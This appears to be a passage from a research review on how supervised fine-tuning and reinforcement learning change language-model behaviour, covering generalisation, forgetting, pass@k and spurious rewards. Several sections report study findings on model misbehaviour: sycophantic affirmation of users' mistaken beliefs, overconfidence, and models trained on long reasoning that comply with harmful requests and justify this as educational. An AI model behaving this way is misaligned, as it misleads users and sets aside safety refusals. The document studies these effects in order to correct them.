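Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With equal weights, the fitted reward for the biased answer is higher by log 3, or about 1.1 points. If the three biased choices get a weight of 0.05 and the correct choice gets 0.95, the correct answer is about 2.6 points ahead. The weight depends on the chosen response, so a good judgement on a question that misleads most people keeps its influence. In a small test, weights based only on whether the question invited bias did not improve on ordinary training.

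Horter and colleagues built their preference data from two sets of multiple-choice questions, keeping one correct and one biased option per question. They simulated annotators by marking the biased option as preferred in three of four comparisons. They then fitted a reward model and used it to train Mistral 7B with GRPO.

On the larger dataset, CogBias, the untrained model chose the correct option 42.4% of the time. Training on the biased comparisons with equal weights reduced this to 1.8%, while training with adjusted weights raised it to 67.6%. When only half the comparisons favoured the biased option, the figures were 47.9% with equal weights and 82.7% with adjusted ones. On the smaller dataset, the adjusted weights gave 49.2%, against 9–10% for the alternatives, but with only 21 test questions, the 8.3-point gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

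The method depends on the judge recognising the bias. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judge, using 20 labelled examples of each type to find the biases on which its estimates pointed the wrong way and reversing those estimates.

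They compared their weights with fixed and random ones, and the results show that the judge's estimates were useful. This test does not show whether adjusting the weights works better than discarding the comparisons the judge flags. The simulated annotators were also simpler than real ones, whose biases may be weaker, mixed together or hard to separate from sound reasons.

Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by only half a point, so the training did no obvious general harm. But the models only chose between A and B, in at most 15 tokens, so the experiment could not show whether correcting one bias had led to another in the length or confidence of ordinary answers.

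### Training on short demonstrations

SFT on short answers is an obvious alternative to a length penalty, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test it. It therefore remains an open question whether SFT would avoid the loss of accuracy and calibration at the same response length.

It plausibly could. SFT doesn't optimize for a high score, so a reward model's preference for confidence would have no direct influence.

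The result would depend on how the developer chose the demonstrations. If the developer used the base model's shortest answers, half of the demonstrations in the invented example would be wrong. Even correct demonstrations could teach overconfidence if an editor had shortened them by cutting qualifications.

SFT aimed at one trait can also change others. Lamparth and colleagues report that Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on warmer conversations without any preference training. The models affirmed users' mistaken beliefs about 40% more often, and their responses became shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Because the models were trained for warmth, these results don't predict what training for brevity would do. A direct test would train one copy of a base model on short, checked answers and another with a length penalty until both wrote equally short responses,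 then compare their accuracy and stated confidence.

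## Whether corrections carry over to changed tasks

A developer who corrects a bias on one set of tasks usually wants the correction to hold on others. Test tasks are out-of-distribution when they differ in kind from the training tasks, for example because a rule has changed. Many researchers expect RL to do better than SFT on such tasks. Much of the support for this view comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained one model by each method and then changed the rules.

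### A card game and a navigation task

The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open-weight model from Meta that accepts text and images. In the card game, GeneralPoints, it had to combine the numbers on four cards into a formula equal to 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them. The prompt always stated the current rule.

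In V-IRL, a navigation task built from real street views, the model followed written directions to a destination. It turned by naming a compass direction ("northeast") during training and a relative direction ("slightly right") in the test. The prompt listed the permitted actions. Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first trained the model with some SFT, then continued from there with either more SFT or PPO, using equal computing power. The SFT demonstrations were correct answers in the required format, without a long chain of thought. During PPO, a program scored each answer and returned a message about any error, and the model had up to five attempts per hand of cards. A formula that made 24 earned 5 points, and a mistake lost 1 to 3.

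The table gives the share of GeneralPoints hands solved and the share of individual V-IRL steps that were correct, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

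RL helped and further SFT hurt in all four tests. The gains from RL were small in the card game, where the trained model still solved only about one hand in seven. In V-IRL with images, models trained with either method completed no more than 1% of routes, because one wrong step makes the whole route a failure.

A single fault could produce the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%, even if the model kept most of its skills. An episode ends after two failed attempts at a step, and the routes that Chu and colleagues print begin with a turn. A model that kept writing "east" where the rule required "left" would fail at that first turn and never reach the steps where it only had to walk forward.

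RL can't have taught the model to follow the changed rule, because face cards were always worth 10 in training and the model got the same reward whether it read the rule or assumed it. The starting model must already have had some ability to follow the rule in the prompt. RL preserved that ability while improving the model's play, but more SFT destroyed the ability.

Repeated attempts also contributed to RL's result. RL raised success under the changed rule by only 0.48 percentage points with one attempt per hand, 2.99 points with five and 5.99 with ten. The SFT demonstrations showed a single correct answer and no feedback, which might have put SFT at a disadvantage. Chu and colleagues therefore also ran SFT on examples that included earlier mistakes and error messages, but performance under the changed rule still fell.

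In other tests from the same study, what the model saw changed but the rules stayed the same. After training on black cards, RL raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised success on a benchmark covering nine cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That benchmark has only 18 routes, so the model went from completing 3 routes to 14 with RL and 2 with SFT. The gain from RL is still large, but the loss from SFT is only one route.

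RL made the model better at recognising the cards in an image, and Chu and colleagues attribute this to the outcome reward. However, the reward for the image version also subtracted 1.5 points when the model misread the cards, so it scored recognition directly as well as the final formula. SFT did badly in this version even under the training rule. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT fitted the many reasoning tokens in each demonstration at the expense of the few that name the cards.

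### Why RL needed SFT first

Every RL run in the card game failed when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT. The base model wrote long, unstructured responses that the program could not extract an answer from, so RL had nothing useful to reinforce. Chu and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict DeepSeek's success with RL alone, since DeepSeek started from a different model. A base model that already follows the format some of the time may not need SFT.

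Too much SFT overfitted the model to the compass directions, leaving less than 1% of steps correct under the relative ones. RL from that starting point did not restore the lost ability, and the training task gave no reward for relative directions. A short stage of SFT can therefore make RL possible, but continuing it too long can remove behaviour that RL would otherwise have kept.

### Instructions that never change

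Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked more closely at failures after SFT, using GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on Sokoban with the commands up, down, left and right, then tested them with prompts that renamed the commands, for example using 1 for up. After SFT on answers alone, both models solved more than 90% of puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones.

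To test whether the models had lost the skill or were ignoring the instructions, Lin and colleagues gave them prompts that introduced new command names, but used a program that accepted only the old ones. A model that followed the instructions would score zero, but Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles and Llama 90%. The models could still play Sokoban but had stopped using the commands listed in the prompt. Early in training, both had mostly used the new names when asked, but they stopped doing so as SFT went on.

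Lin and colleagues blame the fixed prompt. If "up" has the same meaning in every demonstration, a model can reduce its loss without using the sentence that defines the commands. They therefore replaced the four commands in each training example with random words and changed that sentence to define them. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they tried demonstrations with a chain of thought.

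The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen2.5-7B solved. The hard puzzles have a larger grid and a second box.

| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, random symbols | Sokoban, hard puzzles | Cards, faces worth 10 | Cards, faces worth 5 | Cards, faces worth 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
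| SFT with chain of thought | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT with both changes | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the problem with renamed commands. They also helped when face cards were worth 5, but hardly at all when they were worth 11, 12 and 13, the rule Chu and colleagues had used as their test. Under that rule, the model must both notice the new values and calculate with numbers above 10, which it had not seen in training. Varied prompts dealt with the values, and the chain of thought helped with the calculation. The Qwen 2.5 model trained with SFT on Bernoulli bandits had similar difficulty with unfamiliar numbers when it first encountered negative payoffs.

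These results show that SFT can generalise to changed rules, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace RL, because the SFT models learned from reasoning that RL had already improved. The chain-of-thought demonstrations came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same tasks, with the wrong answers removed.

The RL baseline was also weak in places. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT with both changes. The Sokoban experiment rewarded the model for matching an expert's move, much like the UCB-matching reward in the bandit experiments, so it did not test what a model can learn from the outcome of its own play. For each method, Lin and colleagues also reported results for the saved version with the best average over the tests, including those with changed rules. A developer who doesn't know how the task will change can't choose a version this way.

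### Longer training, better data and stronger models

In ordinary SFT on reasoning, the result can depend on when training stops. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several pre-trained models on long solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and a program confirmed their final answers. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics, but it gained little on some science and coding tests and became worse at following instructions. This matched earlier reports that SFT generalises poorly.

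Ren and colleagues then continued training for eight passes. On several tests outside mathematics, performance fell at first, then recovered and ended above its starting level. Responses became much longer as performance fell and shorter again as it recovered. Stopping early would have left a verbose model that seemed unable to generalise, but more of the same training removed much of both problems.

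They also compared different sets of demonstrations, each with about 20,000 examples. The table gives Qwen3-14B's scores on AIME24 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and IFEval (following instructions).

| Demonstrations | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
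| Long reasoning and solution | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The human-written solutions answered the same questions as the two sets above them, but some left out steps. SFT on the human-written solutions lowered the programming score by 17 points and made the model worse at following instructions. The arithmetic game contained no programming or science, yet training on long reasoning about it raised scores in both. Ren and colleagues infer that the model learned general procedures, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake.

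Smaller models gained less from the same data. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved slightly or got worse on every test, and its responses stayed long. Ren and colleagues suggest that weak models copy the length of the reasoning without learning the procedures that make it useful. Demonstrations meant to correct a bias can therefore pass on their style without their content.

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on the same questions and for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results for other abilities were mixed. They acknowledge that the comparison did not match the two methods on compute, and SFT also trained on solutions from a larger model. Still, the comparison shows that a good supply of demonstrations can outweigh any advantage RL has in generalising.

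### Giving SFT as many examples as RL

RL also tends to train on more text than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). GRPO may sample eight responses to each question, while an SFT dataset often contains one. Hou and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and measuring its average score on twelve tests of general reasoning.

The SFT examples came from the larger model Qwen3-14B, from the version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with RL, or from a mixture of both. The smaller datasets had one correct answer per question. The larger ones had 39,623 correct and 98,641 incorrect responses, the same numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts that RL had used.

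| Training | Source of examples | Number of examples | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8 |
| RL | Model's own rollouts | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct answer per question | Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct answer per question | RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, matched rollouts | Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, matched rollouts | RL-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
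| SFT, matched rollouts | 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT lagged well behind RL when trained on one answer per question, but caught up when trained on matched rollouts from the RL-trained model. The 90/10 mixture did slightly better, but its lead of 0.6 is about one standard error, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so it could easily be chance. On Qwen3-8B, the best mixture was 50/50 and led RL by only 0.1.

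RL is still necessary for this result. Nine-tenths of the best mixture came from a model that had been through RL, and the same number of examples from Qwen3-14B raised the average by only 2.9 points. The matching also leaves out training the RL model and sampling its answers. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on behaviour a model learned through RL, which is useful to someone who already has an RL-trained model, but it doesn't show how to get that behaviour without RL.

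The general average also measures more than reasoning. Four of the twelve tests account for nearly 90% of RL's total gain. One of these, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2% and the RL-trained model 45.7%, while SFT on one answer per question from Qwen3-14B gave 1.1%. Since 1.1% is far below chance, the marking program probably often failed to find an answer in the expected form. Some of RL's apparent gain in reasoning may therefore come from better formatting. Formatting was also why RL needed SFT in the card game.

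Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more examples to a greater variety of solution methods. They used another model to label the methods in each response and found 138, many of them rare. A dataset from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods with one response per question and 132 with eight. A model trained on responses that used only common methods used rare methods less often on new tests and got fewer answers right with them. This result supports their explanation, but it counts uses of rare methods and doesn't show how much of the overall gain came from them.

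Hou and colleagues' results on repeating training data seem to conflict with those of Ren and colleagues. At a fixed number of updates, Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes over 2,500 examples than from one pass over 20,000. Hou and colleagues kept the training compute about equal and found that repeating a smaller set did worse than using all the responses once. One possible reason is that long solutions from a much larger model are hard to fit and need repetition, whereas responses from an RL-trained copy of the same model are already close to what the model would write.

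### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Researchers call it forgetting when fine-tuning removes an ability or habit that a model had before, such as rule-following in GeneralPoints or attention to commands in Sokoban. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, offers a general explanation. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, SFT causes more forgetting than RL and shifts the model's output distribution further, because RL samples from the model itself and so tends to stay near its starting point.

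A short calculation shows why the source of the responses matters. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly with probability p. For any policy π that always answers correctly,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_correct) − log p

where π_correct is the starting model's own distribution over correct answers, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The last term is the same for every such policy. The closest one is therefore π_correct itself, which drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions.

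Suppose a model gets a problem wrong half the time, solves it by a familiar method 45% of the time, and solves it by a rarer method 5% of the time. The closest policy that is always right uses the familiar method 90% of the time and the rarer one 10%, and its KL divergence from the original model is log 2, or about 0.69. If every demonstration uses the rarer method, SFT moves the model towards a policy that is just as accurate but has a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3.0. This larger change is more likely to disturb the model's behaviour on other prompts, because the same parameters control its behaviour on all prompts.

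By the closed-form solution, the optimal policy for RL with a small KL penalty is close to the 90/10 one. But Hou and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, used no KL penalty, so the reward alone did not favor one method over another. Any tendency to stay close to the starting model would have to come from sampling, because RL reinforces only what the model already writes and changes it little once nearly every response succeeds. The SFT loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the demonstrated words, so SFT can keep changing a model that already gives the right answer.

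If this explanation is right, SFT should cause little forgetting when its examples are close to what the model already writes. SFT on a random sample of the model's own correct answers has π_correct as its target, so it should preserve as much as RL. The comparison by Hou and colleagues partly fits this prediction, because SFT on examples from the RL-trained copy generalised much better than SFT on the same number from Qwen3-14B. But the two sources also differ in style and in the methods they use, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

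Lin and colleagues tested the effect of distance from the base model more directly by adding a penalty to SFT. One version penalized changes to the model's parameters, and another penalized KL divergence from the base model. Both did better than ordinary answer-only SFT when the instructions changed, but they helped less than training on varied prompts, which made the instructions matter. The penalties could also slightly reduce performance on the original task and on harder ones.

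The results of Ren and colleagues (2026) also limit what distance from the starting model can explain. They trained pre-trained models on long solutions from a larger model. These solutions differ greatly from what a pre-trained model writes, yet enough SFT on them improved performance in programming and science. Ren and colleagues distinguish retaining old abilities from acquiring new ones, and closeness to the starting model mainly explains retention. Pre-trained models also have fewer trained habits to lose than the instruction-tuned models used in many studies of forgetting.

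Closeness preserves good behaviour during RL, but it also preserves any bad behaviour that the reward doesn't penalise. In the example above, the model keeps its 9-to-1 preference for the familiar method because both methods earn the same reward. If the familiar method were needlessly long, the corrected model would be more accurate but would still write too much.

### From reasoning accuracy to biases

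Nearly all the results in these studies measure accuracy on reasoning tasks. Applying them to greediness, overconfidence or sycophancy is an inference, and the few results on other behaviour suggest caution. Ren and colleagues found that long-reasoning SFT raised Qwen3-14B's score on HaluEval, a test of truthfulness, from 54.7% to 72.8%, but the same training made all three models they tested for safety more likely to comply with harmful requests.

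The loss of safety came mostly from the reasoning, since SFT on the same solutions without the long reasoning did much less damage. After SFT with the reasoning, 67.3% of responses to harmful requests contained a self-justification, such as a claim that the answer was for educational purposes, compared with 31.0% after SFT without the reasoning and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and was treating its own refusal as one. If so, a learned procedure can make behaviour worse when it carries over to a changed task.

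The benefit of training on incorrect rollouts may also not transfer to biases. Hou and colleagues found that SFT on wrong math solutions could help. In a sample of those solutions, one model rated the intermediate steps mostly correct in 91% of cases and another in 82%. But a response that flatters a mistaken user or states false certainty is itself an example of the bias, so SFT on such responses would make the bias more likely.

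The frozen-prompt result is easier to apply because it resembles the overcorrection in the sycophancy tests, where models trained by SFT or GRPO rejected many valid corrections. If the user is wrong in every training example, the user's error is a constant feature of training, like the commands in Sokoban. Including users who are right is therefore equivalent to varying the prompt.

In a direct test, a correction to calibration carried over only partly to new tasks. The model trained with a reward for accurate confidence had a much larger calibration error on new tasks than on familiar questions, though a smaller one than the model trained with RL on correctness alone. The experiment had no matching SFT run, so we can't tell whether a correction learned from demonstrations would have carried over as well.

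## Whether reward training adds behaviour the base model lacked

A model cannot learn a response through RL if it never samples that response. Suppose the unbiased response to a prompt has a probability of 0.001. The chance that it appears at least once in a group of 16 samples is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. If all the other responses earn the same reward, the remaining 98.4% of groups give GRPO no reward signal, and the better response takes about 63 groups for that prompt to appear, on average. Its advantage is then large (+3.87 if it is the only success in the group), so most of the delay is the wait for it to appear. The three-arm example was harder still, because RL strengthened a mediocre action in the meantime.

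A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it can produce any behaviour. The dispute is about what the base model can produce in a practical number of attempts.

### Success in one attempt and in many

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average this over a set of problems. Suppose there are two problems, and RL makes a model much more reliable on one but unable to solve the other.

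| Model | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Trained | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model is ahead for up to three attempts and behind from the fourth on.

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

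where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise, so the far end of a pass@k curve can depend on a few single successes.

For a bias, pass@1 usually matters most because a user sees one response. A model that corrects a mistaken user half the time already has the better behaviour, and RL only needs to make it more frequent. Performance at large k shows which behaviours later training could still reinforce. In the example, more RL could raise the base model's 0.02 on the second problem, but not the trained model's 0.

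### Where the base model overtakes

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare base models with their RL-trained versions. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks. The RL versions were all trained with GRPO on a reward for correct answers. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, two other trained models had initial leads of up to nearly 30 points, but their base models also overtook them. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

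The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had not. On AIME24, the 7B base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

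| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at k = 256 came afterwards. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, three showed no early loss at k = 256, scoring between 69.2% and 69.7% on the test problems, slightly higher than the base model.

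A small KL penalty did not help preserve the base model's range when Yue and colleagues tested it. Pass@1 stayed about the same, and pass@128 fell well below its level without the penalty. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

### Lucky guesses

One objection is that when k is large, a model can get a problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model with more varied answers gets more of these lucky hits, which would favour the base model.

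Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. They also removed the 12 AIME24 problems that looked easiest to guess and found a similar trend in the rest. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. The possibility of guessing is a good reason to distrust small differences at large k on AIME, but it doesn't overturn the general finding.

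### Longer training

Another reply is that most RL runs stop too soon. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. The reasoning, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives it, is that RL can find and reinforce solutions new to the model when training lasts long enough and includes unfamiliar kinds of task.

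Simply continuing a run may not work. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which also studies prolonged training, the programming score fell sharply during one extended run. The remedy was to replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model and restart the optimiser.

The researchers reset the reference policy for stability, but the closed-form solution suggests that resets also let the policy move further from where it started. Suppose the reward and β make the optimal policy multiply the odds of a correct response by 10. A response with a probability of 0.1% then rises to about 1%. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next optimum raises the probability to about 9%, and the one after that raises it to about 50%. A long run with resets can therefore turn a very rare solution into a common one, if the model samples it often enough for RL to get near each optimum.

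### Newer tests of what RL adds

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 released RL models, including the second version of ProRL, on physics and mathematics. All of them started from models that already wrote long chains of thought. Yang's main point is that every score depends on a limit on response length, since a model that runs out of tokens before answering gets nothing. Leaving aside newly solved problems, a gain in pass@1 splits into two parts:

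finishing = (change in share finished) × (trained model's accuracy when finished)

reliability = (base model's share finished) × (change in accuracy when finished)

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its responses and gets 70% of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right. The score rises from 42% to 67.5%. Of that 25.5-point gain, 22.5 points come from finishing more responses and only 3 from higher accuracy on finished responses.

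Yang calls the remaining part reach. It is the trained model's score on problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight samples, minus the base model's score on problems that the trained model finished and got wrong in all eight. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of the 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up as successes when Yang resampled or read the responses. The ProRL model's whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing.

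Raising the token limit removed much of the advantage that RL had given models by helping them finish. On problems where RL had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens, the base models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80%.

This is strong evidence against large gains in reach, but eight samples are few, and very little of the training data was physics. The main physics set also left out problems that one base model never solved, which limits how much gain in reach it could show. However, Yang got a similar result on 671 unfiltered problems.

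Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested much larger values of k. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They also built a hybrid that generates text with the base model but uses the trained model's most probable token wherever the two models' top tokens differ.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
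| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappeared only at k = 256. Guessing may have helped the base model catch up, since it gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 responses, compared with 8.0 for the trained model.

The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, yet in the main experiment it recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. At k = 256 it scored about 6 points higher than the trained model, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. It led the base model by a similar margin, but that lead could be due to chance. Most of RL's benefit could therefore be kept without much of the loss in variety. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RL created new solutions, because the hybrid combines two models and even 256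 samples can't show everything a model might write.

The trained model began its responses with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain from training. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points reduced pass@1 from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the trained model had evidently learned when a check was useful.

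*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong with its most probable response and the trained model got right. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5%. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning, though formatting had a much larger effect.

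### Gains from random rewards

If one opening word can recover a third of RL's gain, some of that gain may need little information from the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. Rewarding incorrect answers added 24.6 points in an early version of the results, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote.

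With random rewards, each response's advantage is zero on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to GRPO's clipping of probability ratios, which can still give training an overall direction. Suppose the ratio's limits are 0.8 and 1.2. When a token with a probability of 0.02 drifts above 0.024, clipping removes updates that would raise it further but keeps those that would bring it back down. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08, so clipping never holds back its rise. If it falls below 0.72, however, clipping removes updates that would lower it further and keeps those that would raise it. Random rewards can therefore make common choices more common. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such choice was to reason in the style of computer code, which tended to help.

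Other researchers dispute this account. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checking, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. One rival explanation is that Qwen had seen the test during pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the experiment on newly generated calculations. Qwen's training was unstable with random rewards. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and even exceeded the score from its best of 16 samples, which Llama did not manage. This suggests that an accurate reward can do more than select among a handful of existing attempts.

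*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's responses are. The paper also says that its training data was not among the data used for Qwen2.5-Math. Qwen2.5-Math could still have memorised test problems, and the paper acknowledges that Qwen's developers had reported possible overlap in the MATH data.

Changing the prompt can have as large an effect as training with random rewards. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak and colleagues argue that a model said to reason better after training should at least beat the base model with a good prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens.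 Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem changed the result substantially, although the strings contained no problem to solve.

Training on a single real problem can also have a large effect. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on one school mathematics problem, and its accuracy on the MATH test set rose from about 2% to 40%. One problem can hardly teach that much mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities or answer formats that the model had not been using.

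An improvement after RL is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught the improved behaviour. It is fairer to compare the result with a run that uses the same prompts but random rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. Experiments on biases would benefit from the same control, although clipping should make a bias worse by strengthening the model's common choices, such as picking the greedy arm or agreeing with the user. Clipping is therefore a less likely explanation for a fall in greediness or sycophancy than for a rise in mathematics scores, but the prompt format could still account for some of the fall.

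### Demonstrations before rewards

SFT can supply a behaviour that the model almost never samples. In the three-arm example, one demonstration of the best arm raises the share of groups of 16 that contain it from 1.6% to 9%. If further demonstrations raised the arm's probability to 0.1, it would appear in 81% of groups, and RL could then reinforce it. In the card game described earlier, RL failed without a first stage of SFT for much the same reason.

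Yue and colleagues found that SFT on a stronger model's reasoning can also help a model solve more problems when it gets many attempts. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on responses from DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned version clearly outperformed the base model at every number of attempts tested, while an RL-trained version outperformed it only when the number of attempts was small. The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because DeepSeek-R1 is much larger and its responses contained information that the outcome reward did not.

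*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies RL to make the new reasoning more reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This is the clearest recent evidence for RL going beyond the base model, but the new reasoning came from the teacher.

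Guidance doesn't always help. Yang trained an 8B model on physics problems it almost never solved, and supplied the physical set-up of each problem in one of five ways. None of them clearly improved on plain RL on new problems. The reward raised the success rate on a training problem only after the model had sampled a success on it. Two released models trained with similar help, QuestA and KnowRL, had a reach of at most 1.8 points. Yang's run was small, so it is weak evidence against more extensive teaching.

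Training on very hard problems without guidance can sharply reduce test accuracy, as Hu and colleagues found when they trained small models on a single problem with a success rate below 5%. GRPO's advantage formula reduced this risk. On moderately difficult problems, more rollouts sped up training but did not raise test accuracy.

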